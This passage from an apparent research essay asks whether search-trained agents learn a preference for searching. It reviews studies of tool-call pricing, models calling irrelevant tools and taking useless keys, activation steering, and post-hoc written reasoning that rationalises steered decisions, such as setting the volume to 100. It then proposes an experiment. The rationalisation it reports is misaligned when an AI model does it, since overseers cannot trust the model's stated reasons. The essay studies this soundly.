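Both models made the most queries when queries were free, including when one, two or three clues were missing. Most of the drop in queries came with the lowest price, and quadrupling that price had little further effect. This is the pattern to expect if the models make some queries only because they are free. But with four missing clues, accuracy also fell sharply once queries had a price, so the models probably gave up useful queries too. They may have reacted to the mention of a price without weighing it against the benefit of a query.

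These models and puzzles are very different from Search-R1 and its questions. An agent might also ignore a price because it is bad at budgeting. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier agents in four environments and found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between an agent's general ability and its awareness of its budget.

### Useless tools and useless keys

Zeng and colleagues also tested models on requests for which every available tool was irrelevant. Leading models called a tool anyway about 20% of the time, and open models about 38%. The models may have mistaken the tools for relevant ones, so these figures don't show that they would use a tool they knew to be useless.

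In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a task in which useless actions are easier to identify. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to cross a grid in which a key opened a door, then removed the door and left the key. The model could see the whole grid, but it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In another grid, the model could take either of two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it were indifferent to the key.

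Unlike the agent in the maze game, this model was never rewarded in training for using keys on these grids. It may have been drawn to the key because keys usually matter in the games and stories it learned from. A search agent might likewise favor a search tool because of associations it had before reinforcement learning, so any test for a preference learned during that training must also be run on the starting model.

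### Looking inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the decision to call a tool in models' internal activations. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, took questions on which a model was likely or unlikely to call a tool and compared its average activations h in the two groups. The difference gives a direction

v⃗ = mean(h, likely to call) − mean(h, unlikely to call).

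They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model responded. In five general-purpose models, a multiplier of −2 stopped all tool calls, and a multiplier of 2 raised the call rate to 82% in one model and 100% in the other four.

The direction also affected calls to six tools that the researchers hadn't used to find it, so it seems to control a general readiness to call tools. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found that researchers can also read and change which tool a model chooses. But neither result shows that a model values calling tools. Whether a model calls a tool out of habit, to check something or because it prefers to, the cause must affect its activations, so a direction that triggers tool calls could exist in each case.

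A model's written reasons for searching are not reliable evidence either. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained simple classifiers on two models' activations to predict whether the models would call a tool. The predictions were highly accurate even before the models had written any reasoning. At the strongest setting, pushing the activations towards or away from a tool call changed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases.

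The model's written reasoning often justified the changed decision. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the intervention, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. So if a search agent writes that it needs to confirm an answer, it may have decided to search before it came up with that reason. An early decision isn't necessarily a habit, though, because a model could also judge that it needs a tool before it writes anything.

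Cheng and colleagues found that a model's activations can show whether it needs a tool even when its behavior doesn't match that need, which is more suggestive of habit. But those models, like the ones in the steering experiments, had not been through Search-R1's training.

### An experiment that could separate the readings

To find out whether training creates a preference for searching, researchers could compare a Search-R1 agent with the model it started from, without updating either during the test. They would use questions that both models reliably answer from memory, and change one condition at a time:

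1. **Price:** a correct answer earns 100 points, and each search costs 0, 1, 5 or 20. The software shows the running cost after each search, much as *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) does with the remaining budget. A comparison group pays the same prices without being told, as in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).
2. **Known answer:** the prompt contains the answer and states that it has been verified.
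3. **Broken tool:** the agent sees several searches return random text and learns that the tool won't recover.
4. **Lost reward:** any search forfeits all the points for that question.
5. **Another useless tool:** the agent can also call a tool unrelated to the question, at the same price as a search.
6. **Unfamiliar route:** the agent has to enter a new command before it can search.

Comparing search with another priced tool would show whether the agent understands prices and whether it treats search differently. Making search available through an unfamiliar command would help separate a preference from a habit. An agent that wants to search should learn the new command, while a habit tied to the old format should weaken.

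The best evidence for a learned preference would be an agent that gave up points to use a broken search engine, took an unfamiliar route to reach it and refused to give up points for the other tool, while the starting model did none of these things. If the agent stopped searching when it meant losing one point, indifference would be a more likely explanation. If it kept searching in the familiar format but stopped in the new one, habit would be more likely.

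The main difficulty is that a small agent trained on one short prompt may not understand the new rules. If it also pays for the unrelated tool, researchers can learn little from its searches about what it values. They could first teach it to respond to prices using tasks that don't involve search, but they would have to check that this training hadn't changed how it searches.
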